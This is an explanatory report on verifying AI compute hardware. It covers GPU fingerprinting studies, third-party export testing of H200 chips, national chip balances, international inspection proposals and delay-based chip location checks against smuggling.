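Three studies from 2026 try to identify the hardware that produced an answer. The February study, by Monfared and colleagues, uses the rounding differences that make answers hard to check. A fixed calculation produces a pattern of tiny errors that depends on the GPU's design. The respondent computes this pattern and uses it to scramble the data for the main test, so a different GPU model should give the wrong result or take too long.

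The pattern is the same for every GPU of a given model, so the challenger needs a reference result for each model but doesn't have to register individual chips. The respondent can still forward the task to another GPU of the same model. The team considers this acceptable, but it isn't acceptable for a regulator counting chips at a particular site.

The main test checks whether a GPU's memory is free. The challenger fills 60 gigabytes of the memory with random data and later asks for a digest that requires reading the data in an unpredictable order. If the owner has moved the data to the server's ordinary memory to make room for something else, the GPU has to fetch it over a slower link. In 550 measurements on an H100, this added more than 350 milliseconds. Running a large language model on the same GPU pushed out some of the data and caused a visible delay.

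This is evidence about use, which the bound alone doesn't provide. But the test works by occupying most of the memory the owner paid for. The team's continuous puzzles need less memory but draw more power and slow down the owner's work. The experiments covered the T4 and H100 GPUs. The team doesn't report rates of false alarms or missed violations, and says its measurements are not cryptographic proof.

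#### Timing maps

A GPU contains many processor blocks, and some are closer than others to a given part of the memory. In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (June 2026), Alpay and Alpay measure how long each block takes to reach different memory locations and map the delays. An ordinary customer can make such a map on a rented GPU without administrator rights.

The researchers kept one Blackwell card, an RTX 5090, under full load for six hours and made 358 maps. Each had a correlation of at least 0.9997 with the first, where 1 would mean an identical pattern. A second Blackwell card, an RTX PRO 6000, stayed above 0.9998 in its own test. A simple classifier used the patterns of individual blocks to assign all 358 blocks to the right card.

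The two cards are different products, so telling them apart doesn't show that the maps can identify an individual chip. Counting the blocks would also have distinguished them, because the RTX 5090 has 170 and the RTX PRO 6000 has 188. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge that they haven't shown that the maps can distinguish two cards of the same model, and they rely on earlier research for that claim.

The maps are more convincing as evidence of a chip's type. A B200 consists of two pieces of silicon, and the timings split its 148 blocks into two groups of 74. Reaching memory on the other piece took 30 extra clock cycles, or about 15 billionths of a second. An H200 split into two groups of 66, and an older V100 didn't split. These patterns fit the chips' designs, but the study covered only five GPUs, each a different model, so it can't show how much the patterns vary between chips of the same model.

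Alpay and Alpay put a summary of each map into a certificate with digests of the data. Without a manufacturer's signature, the certificate shows that the summary matches the stored data but not that the data came from a real GPU. The customer has to control the measurement even though the provider runs the machine.

### Recognising the individual chip

In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (May 2026), Tee and Happel tested GPUs of the same model. Their program makes a GPU's processor blocks race to add 1 to a shared counter, over many rounds. Small manufacturing differences affect which block reaches the counter first, so the order serves as a fingerprint.

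The owner could easily fake a fixed fingerprint by recording it and sending the recording. Tee and Happel therefore start each race from a number called a seed, which changes the delays and the choice of competitors, so the same chip produces a different fingerprint for each seed. Somebody has to register the chip's responses to many seeds before the chip is sold, and the challenger later picks one it hasn't used.

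They rented 24 H200s and ran the program ten times per seed on each GPU, using two seeds, for a total of 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds. Eight of every ten runs served as the registered set and the other two as the test. With a single test run, the closest registered fingerprint belonged to the right GPU 98.8% of the time. Using the better match from two runs raised this to 100%, but the 95% confidence interval has a lower bound of 98.5%, so the result is compatible with an error rate of up to about one check in 67.

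Twenty-four chips are very few compared with a data centre's 10,000, and the more chips there are, the more likely it is that two have similar fingerprints. The accuracy figures also come from choosing the closest match among registered chips, so they don't measure how often an unregistered chip could pass as a registered one, which an inspector would need to know.

Registering a chip could take nearly 12 hours of testing before sale. This assumes a new seed every day for five years, or 1,826 seeds, with eight runs per seed as in the study. Less frequent checks or fewer runs per seed would shorten the testing.

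Tee and Happel say more work is needed to determine whether the fingerprints survive transport, restarts and temperature changes. They also don't know whether an owner could simulate a chip's responses or speed up the program. The method is attractive because the chip holds no secret key for an attacker to extract.

| Test | Identifies | Registered beforehand | GPUs in the study | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
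| Rounding pattern (Monfared and colleagues) | Model | One reference result per model | T4 and H100 | Not given |
| Timing map (Alpay and Alpay) | Type of chip; same-model cards not compared | A reference pattern, or a first map of the card | Five, all different models | None in 358 blocks from two cards |
| Race between blocks (Tee and Happel) | Individual chip | Every chip, with many seeds | 24 H200s | 1.2% with one run, none with two |

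### Testing a shipment in a laboratory

The US government already requires measurement for some exports. Since the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January, the Commerce Department has considered applications to sell chips such as the H200 to China case by case if the chip's total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 has a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second.

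The rule requires third-party testing of performance. An independent laboratory must review every shipment before it leaves the United States, but it may test a representative sample it chooses instead of every chip. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States, test the chips there, and have no financial interest in the deal apart from its fee.

The rule requires confirmation that the chip's TPP, its memory bandwidth, the speed of its connections and the capacity of the memory packaged with it are "at or below" the figures in the exporter's application. This check would catch an exporter who described a powerful chip as a weaker one to get a licence.

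A laboratory can measure a chip's capacity better than a remote challenger can because it has the chip and chooses the software, power and cooling. The chip's owner can't secretly run the test at half speed. But a speed test still gives only a lower bound on capacity. If the firmware limited a chip to 900 TFLOP/s and the buyer could later remove the limit, the test wouldn't reveal the extra capacity. The laboratory would also have to examine the chip's design and firmware.

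Peak performance is a calculated figure. Netlib's *Theoretical Peak Performance* includes a joking definition of it as the speed a vendor is "guaranteed never to exceed". The result depends on the clock speed, and Lockwood's *peak FLOPS* notes that suppliers have used different clock speeds for the same chip. One supplier used 1,095 MHz for the A100, although the chip could reach 1,410 MHz. The higher speed would raise the result by 29%. Manufacturers normally do the calculation themselves. AMD (2026) publishes export-control figures for its server processors and warns that they can change without notice. An independent laboratory can at least check the assumptions behind such figures.

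The value of the certificate also depends on the sample, and the rule sets no minimum sample size. If an exporter hid 100 chips more powerful than declared in a shipment of 10,000, a random sample of 50 would miss all of them about 60% of the time, and a sample of 300 about 5% of the time. If the whole shipment were mislabelled, properly testing one chip would be enough to detect it.

The exporter names the laboratory in its application and presumably pays the fee, so a laboratory that wants more work has some reason to be accommodating. It also has a reason to be strict, because Commerce can disqualify it at any time. There is little experience with this arrangement so far. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that H200 exports to China were still "minimal" in mid-July.

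Testing may cost much more than the laboratory's fee. *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) says that a 25% import tariff would presumably apply to chips brought into the United States for the test. On a $30,000 chip, that would be $7,500.

#### After the test

A passing test shows what the sampled chips could do in the laboratory, but not who receives them. According to Times of AI's *NYT* (2026), a New York Times investigation found that the Commerce Department had cleared H200 server assembly by a Beijing company that had an empty office and ties to a blacklisted firm.

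The test also does not show where the chips stay. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August. Each company must keep most of the chips it may buy under its American licence outside mainland China. If Tee and Happel's method proves reliable, a laboratory could help with later checks by registering each chip's fingerprint, but it would then have to handle every chip instead of a sample.

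### Counting operations inside the chip

A meter inside a declared chip could show if its owner had understated how much it had been used. The meter would count operations as the chip did them, even if nobody had set a test. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that H100s already have performance counters that manufacturers could adapt for this purpose.

The existing counters aren't secure enough. Monfared and colleagues warn that someone who controls the server can reset, forge or suppress them, and NVIDIA switches them off in the GPU's protected mode. A reliable meter would have to sign its count, combining measurement with attestation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also describes a more ambitious design, in which a separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure monitors everything that enters and leaves the AI chip.

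### Measurement and attestation compared

| Method | Main cost | Maker's help | False claim it can catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timed task | Interrupting the chips | None | Too much total speed |
| Rounding pattern or timing map | Reference GPUs and short tests | None | A cheap model declared as a dearer one |
| Individual fingerprint | Registering every chip before sale | Access to new chips | One chip substituted for another |
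| Laboratory test | Fees, transport and possibly tariffs | Design details | Wrong specification, high or low, for the sampled chips |
| Signed internal meter | New firmware or hardware | Essential | Too little use of a declared chip |
| Attestation | Little per check, once chips have keys | Essential | Invented chips, wrong model or altered firmware |

A two-second task once a day would take up about 0.002% of the chips' time, although stopping a large training run might waste more than the two seconds. Attestation interferes less with the chips' work, but the manufacturer has to build keys into them first. Timed tasks are therefore most attractive for older chips and for relying parties who don't trust the manufacturer.

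Signed reports and a timed task are harder to cheat together than separately. Someone who has extracted a GPU's key can sign reports on a laptop, but the laptop would be too slow to pass the timed task. Someone who borrows fast machines can finish the task in time, but can't sign as the declared GPUs. To pass both checks without the declared chips or their owner's help, a cheat would need the extracted keys and enough borrowed computing power to answer on time.

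## How could capacity that nobody declared be found?

A provider that owns 3,000 accelerators and declares 1,000 can pass every signature check and speed test, because these cover only the accelerators it declared. Finding the other 2,000 requires evidence that the provider doesn't control, such as the manufacturer's sales records, an electricity bill or a report from an employee.

### A balance of chips

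For a whole country, the simplest approach is a subtraction:

unexplained chips = made + imported − exported − scrapped − declared

Here it is with invented figures:

| | Chips |
|---|---|
| Made in the country | 100,000 |
| Imported | + 1,000,000 |
| Exported | − 60,000 |
| Scrapped | − 40,000 |
| Should be in the country | 1,000,000 |
| Declared | − 980,000 |
| Unexplained | 20,000 |

The 20,000 chips may be in a secret data centre, on a ship or in a warehouse. They may also have been thrown out. If 2% of a million chips failed during the year and their owners discarded them without recording it, that alone would account for the gap. Owners can also report working chips as scrapped, so inspectors would want to watch old chips being destroyed.

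Small errors in the large figures matter more. If the true import figure were 3% higher, the remainder would be 50,000, and if it were 3% lower, the remainder would be −10,000, meaning that the country had declared more chips than it could have.

Even a remainder of zero does little to show that the country has declared all its chips. It could declare exactly 1,000,000, matching the import records, and have 30,000 more that the records missed. If each of these peaked at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and ran at 40% utilisation, together they would pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in under ten days and California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 96 days.

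### Who keeps the records

The records are best at the start of the supply chain. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that one company, TSMC, fabricates almost all advanced chips, and that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that accelerators use. Memory sales therefore provide a second way to count accelerators. If an accelerator model needs eight stacks of memory, and the three companies sold eight million stacks for it, at most a million of those accelerators can exist.

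Chips become harder to trace after they leave the factory, and each sale is an opportunity to smuggle them. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), told Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user.

Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which researchers have traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Of the rest, Chinese owners have about 1.1 million, and a mix of small companies and unknown owners has 3.4 million. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more tracing would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, or 5% of the total. This estimate depends on tracing that nobody has done yet, so it is an unreliable upper limit on how many chips someone could be hiding.

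Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), by a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 (90% confidence interval 290,000 to 1.6 million). H100-equivalents weight each chip by its speed relative to an NVIDIA H100. The smuggled chips make up only about 3% of the world's stock, but they match what xAI, a leading American AI developer, had at the time.

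The interval is so wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is discovered. Epoch AI allows for 10% to 80%. As a cross-check, it made one estimate from chips that went missing on their way to customers and another from sellers in the Chinese market, with medians of about 530,000 and 700,000. The agreement is encouraging, though the two estimates draw on some of the same cases.

The balance also works for a single company. Megaspeed, the Singapore-based firm that senators asked NVIDIA's chief executive about, imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA GPUs, according to press reports quoted by Epoch AI. NVIDIA catalogued Megaspeed servers holding the equivalent of some 86,000. Epoch AI converts the remaining 50,000 to about 111,000 H100-equivalents because most of them seem to be newer, faster GPUs. A balance that ignored GPU type would miss more than half of that capacity. But a gap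 in the records isn't proof of smuggling, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none of these GPUs went to China.

Some of the evidence is public. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) combines Chinese government records, South-East Asian trade data and company registers to trace three routes by which restricted NVIDIA chips probably reach China, including purchases by universities. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) proposed requiring owners to notify the US government whenever they export, re-export or sell a controlled chip. These notices would record a chip's intermediate transfers, but a smuggler wouldn't file one, and the missing notice would become evidence only when the chip turned up somewhere else.

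### Three proposals for verifying an agreement

Countries that agreed to limit AI development would find the balance harder to strike, because the party hiding the chips might be a government. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) combines self-reports with inspections and the monitoring of chip factories. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, including these two, and ask how small a hidden site has to be before the methods fail.

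| Proposal | What begins as a declaration | What checks it | Access needed | Readiness, in the researchers' view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | Where the chips are and what they have been doing | Chip counts, cameras, factory monitoring, repeats of declared work | Data centres and chip factories | Inspections could start now; most other methods need years of research |
| Baker and colleagues | Which models, data and code ran on the chips | Chip security features, network taps, power sensors, whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence | Servers and staff; less for intelligence | Staff-based layers are nearly ready; a cheat could probably get around the technical ones |
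| Koopmanschap and Barten | Most existing chips, when a country joins | Sales records, whistleblowers, satellites, electricity records | None for satellites; airspace for aircraft; utilities for electricity records | Sound for known and new chips; weak for small hidden sites |

#### Counting chips, then hours

Scher and Thiergart would track chips, which come from few factories, instead of searching for secret data centres. Data centres can be hard to spot, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several sites. Inspectors would visit the declared sites, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none left. This needs no new technology, but governments would have to let foreign inspectors in. Scher and Thiergart argue that more access can often make up for missing technology.

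Once inspectors know how many chips a site has, they can also compare the chip-hours available with the chip-hours used for permitted work, a method known as compute accounting. A site with 5,000 chips has 10.8 million chip-hours available in 90 days. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 6.9 million chip-hours if each chip runs at 40% of a 10¹⁵ FLOP/s peak. If the inspectors confirm that permitted work used 9.8 million chip-hours, only a million are left, too few for a secret run of that size.

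But seven such sites would together have seven million unexplained chip-hours, which is enough if their owner can train one model across all of them. Scher and Thiergart conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres. Confirming the permitted work is also difficult. One method is to repeat part of it, which requires a computer that both countries trust not to leak their secrets.

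#### Evidence from people

The first three of Baker and colleagues' layers are technical: security features in the chips, taps on the network between them, and sensors that measure things like power use. Inspectors could add the taps and sensors later, so these could suit chips that countries already own. They would help show whether a known data centre was doing undeclared work. But inspectors can't install them at a site they haven't found, so the other three layers (whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence) matter more for hidden sites.

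Baker and colleagues say that the value of a whistleblower programme depends on the number of accomplices and their loyalty. Suppose each person who knows about a hidden site has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one person reports it that year is 87% if 200 people know and under 10% if ten do. A government that chose loyal staff and threatened their families could lower both figures.

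A country might also refuse to cooperate. Baker and colleagues note that the parties could treat refusal as a sign of a violation, as they can in nuclear non-proliferation, or define it as a violation itself. The other parties would then have grounds to act if an inspector were turned away from a building, even without knowing how many chips were inside.

#### Searching for buildings

Large data centres are hard to disguise because they give off a lot of heat. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and usually has water-cooling equipment that looks oddly large beside its small building. A site with 1,000 has cooling units like those on a hospital or hotel, and an installation of 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

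Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that the smallest data centre satellite searches can find has a capacity of roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. The figure comes from one test of software that classifies buildings from satellite images. The software found every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four smaller ones. Four is a small sample, and intelligence agencies may do better, as the researchers acknowledge. But one of the eight proposals they compare would monitor clusters of as few as 16 H100s, far below the estimated limit.

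Electricity records have a similar limit. Data centres draw a steady load day and night, but so do cryptocurrency mines and some factories, and a 100-kilowatt load does not stand out among those of millions of ordinary businesses. Power use is also only a rough guide to the number of chips, because newer models do more work per watt.

All this assumes that the owner isn't trying to hide the capacity. If the owner is, Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They are more optimistic about keeping declared chips from breaking the rules and making sure that new chips enter monitored sites. In the worst case, inspectors could cut the power to the declared chips, and governments could stop the few factories that make new ones. The analysis covers only whether this is technically feasible, not whether any government would agree to it.

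If a country tracked every new chip, it would need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement began. The hidden stock couldn't grow after that, but it could become more dangerous, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same computing power.

### Distance from delay

A different way to keep the balance up to date is to ask each chip where it is. GPS is a poor choice for this. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, its signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre, and people can fake them easily. The main alternative is to time a message. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a question and measures how long the answer takes:

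greatest possible distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 km in optical fibre. If the answer comes back after 2 milliseconds, the signal spent at most one millisecond travelling each way, so the chip is within about 200 km if the signal went through fibre. Radio signals travel through air nearly as fast as light in a vacuum, so an inspector who wants a limit that holds even if the operator cheats should use 300 km.

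Transformer gives the example of a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia. If the landmark is in Kuala Lumpur and the answer takes 2 milliseconds, the chip can't be in China, which is well over 1,000 km away. An answer from Shenzhen, about 2,500 km away, would take at least 17 milliseconds.

A chip's owner can delay an answer but can't make it arrive faster than light, so a smuggled chip in Shenzhen can't appear to be in Kuala Lumpur. A chip that hasn't been smuggled can easily appear further away than it is, because of a congested network or an indirect cable route. A millisecond spent preparing the answer adds 150 km to the 300 km limit. A slow answer is therefore a reason to test again or ask questions, but it doesn't prove smuggling.

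Using several landmarks narrows the area. If two servers 500 km apart each get an answer from the chip in 2 milliseconds, the chip must be within 300 km of both. Circles of that radius around the servers overlap in a lens-shaped area 100 km wide and about 330 km long.

#### Tying the answer to the chip

Any computer in Kuala Lumpur could answer a plain ping quickly. The answer is evidence about a particular chip only if the chip signs it with its private key. If the question includes a nonce, a laptop next to the landmark can't reuse answers that the chip signed earlier. It has to forward the question to the chip in Shenzhen and wait for a signed answer, and the delay shows that the chip isn't in Kuala Lumpur.

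If someone extracts the key, the laptop can sign for itself. Scher and Thiergart consider key protection the main security issue for this method. The hardware fingerprints that researchers tested on H200s might one day tie an answer to a chip without a stored key. But those tests took seconds, which is too slow to measure distance, because light travels 300,000 km in one second. Inspectors would need a separate, faster exchange for that, and some way to show that the same chip took part in both the exchange and the fingerprint test.

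#### Accuracy and cost

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, judged methods of locating a chip by whether they were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. As Feldgoise told Tavenner, only timed pings and physical inspections met all four criteria. Mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and other kinds of geolocation did not meet the security criterion.

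Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), citing Tech Times, gives CSET's figure for the accuracy as about 20 miles (32 km) at best, which corresponds to a round trip of about a third of a millisecond in fibre. That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to tell apart two data centres in the same town, and it does not show who is using the chip. Location is harder to establish near borders. Hanoi is less than 200 km from China, so a chip that answers a server there in 2 milliseconds could be in part of southern China. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2*, a critique of the plan, warns that smugglers could choose such places on purpose.

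CSET describes the cost as "feasible but non-trivial". IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024) had estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The difference may be partly due to design. According to R Street Institute, CSET found that signing in software was the cheapest option but the least secure. Signing in hardware is the most secure, but can't help with chips that customers already have. CSET recommended a middle option, in which the chip's firmware signs the answer, with between 39 and 500 landmark servers around the world.

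AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* quotes a former Intel firmware engineer who doubts that the update would be much work for NVIDIA. R Street Institute is more worried about the update's effect on security. The part of the chip that holds the key is supposed to be isolated, and connecting it to a global network of servers would give attackers a new way in. Some export-controlled chips have no such protected area.

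CSET also compared pings with inspections in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. CSET couldn't determine from the simulation how many smugglers the system would deter, which Feldgoise calls unknowable. CSET expects pings to produce leads for inspectors to follow up and to make smuggling more expensive, but it also says the method's "significant shortcomings" have had too little attention.

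### Chips that don't answer

A chip that is switched off, in a crate or behind a firewall doesn't return a ping. The missing reply is informative only to someone who knows that the chip exists and where it should be. CSET therefore recommends that a single body keep track of where each chip is supposed to be and check that it is there, even after the chip changes hands. This body could be the Commerce Department's export bureau, the chip designers or a trusted third party. If each owner reported only its own chips, a smuggler could sell chips to a shell company that never reported anything.

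With such a list, the balance no longer depends on large totals. Inspectors can ask the last known owner about each chip that doesn't respond, as NVIDIA can when a GPU it sold is missing from Fleet Intelligence. Many of those chips will be broken or in storage. Inspectors also need some power over owners who won't account for their chips. Voltgrid News observes that NVIDIA hasn't said what will happen to cloud companies that refuse its location requirement.

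The list covers only chips whose maker takes part. The Chip Security Act would apply to chips exported under American rules. A chip that a Chinese company designed and made for use in China would not be on any American list, and nothing would require it to respond to an American server. To include such chips in the balance, inspectors would have to count them at the Chinese factory.
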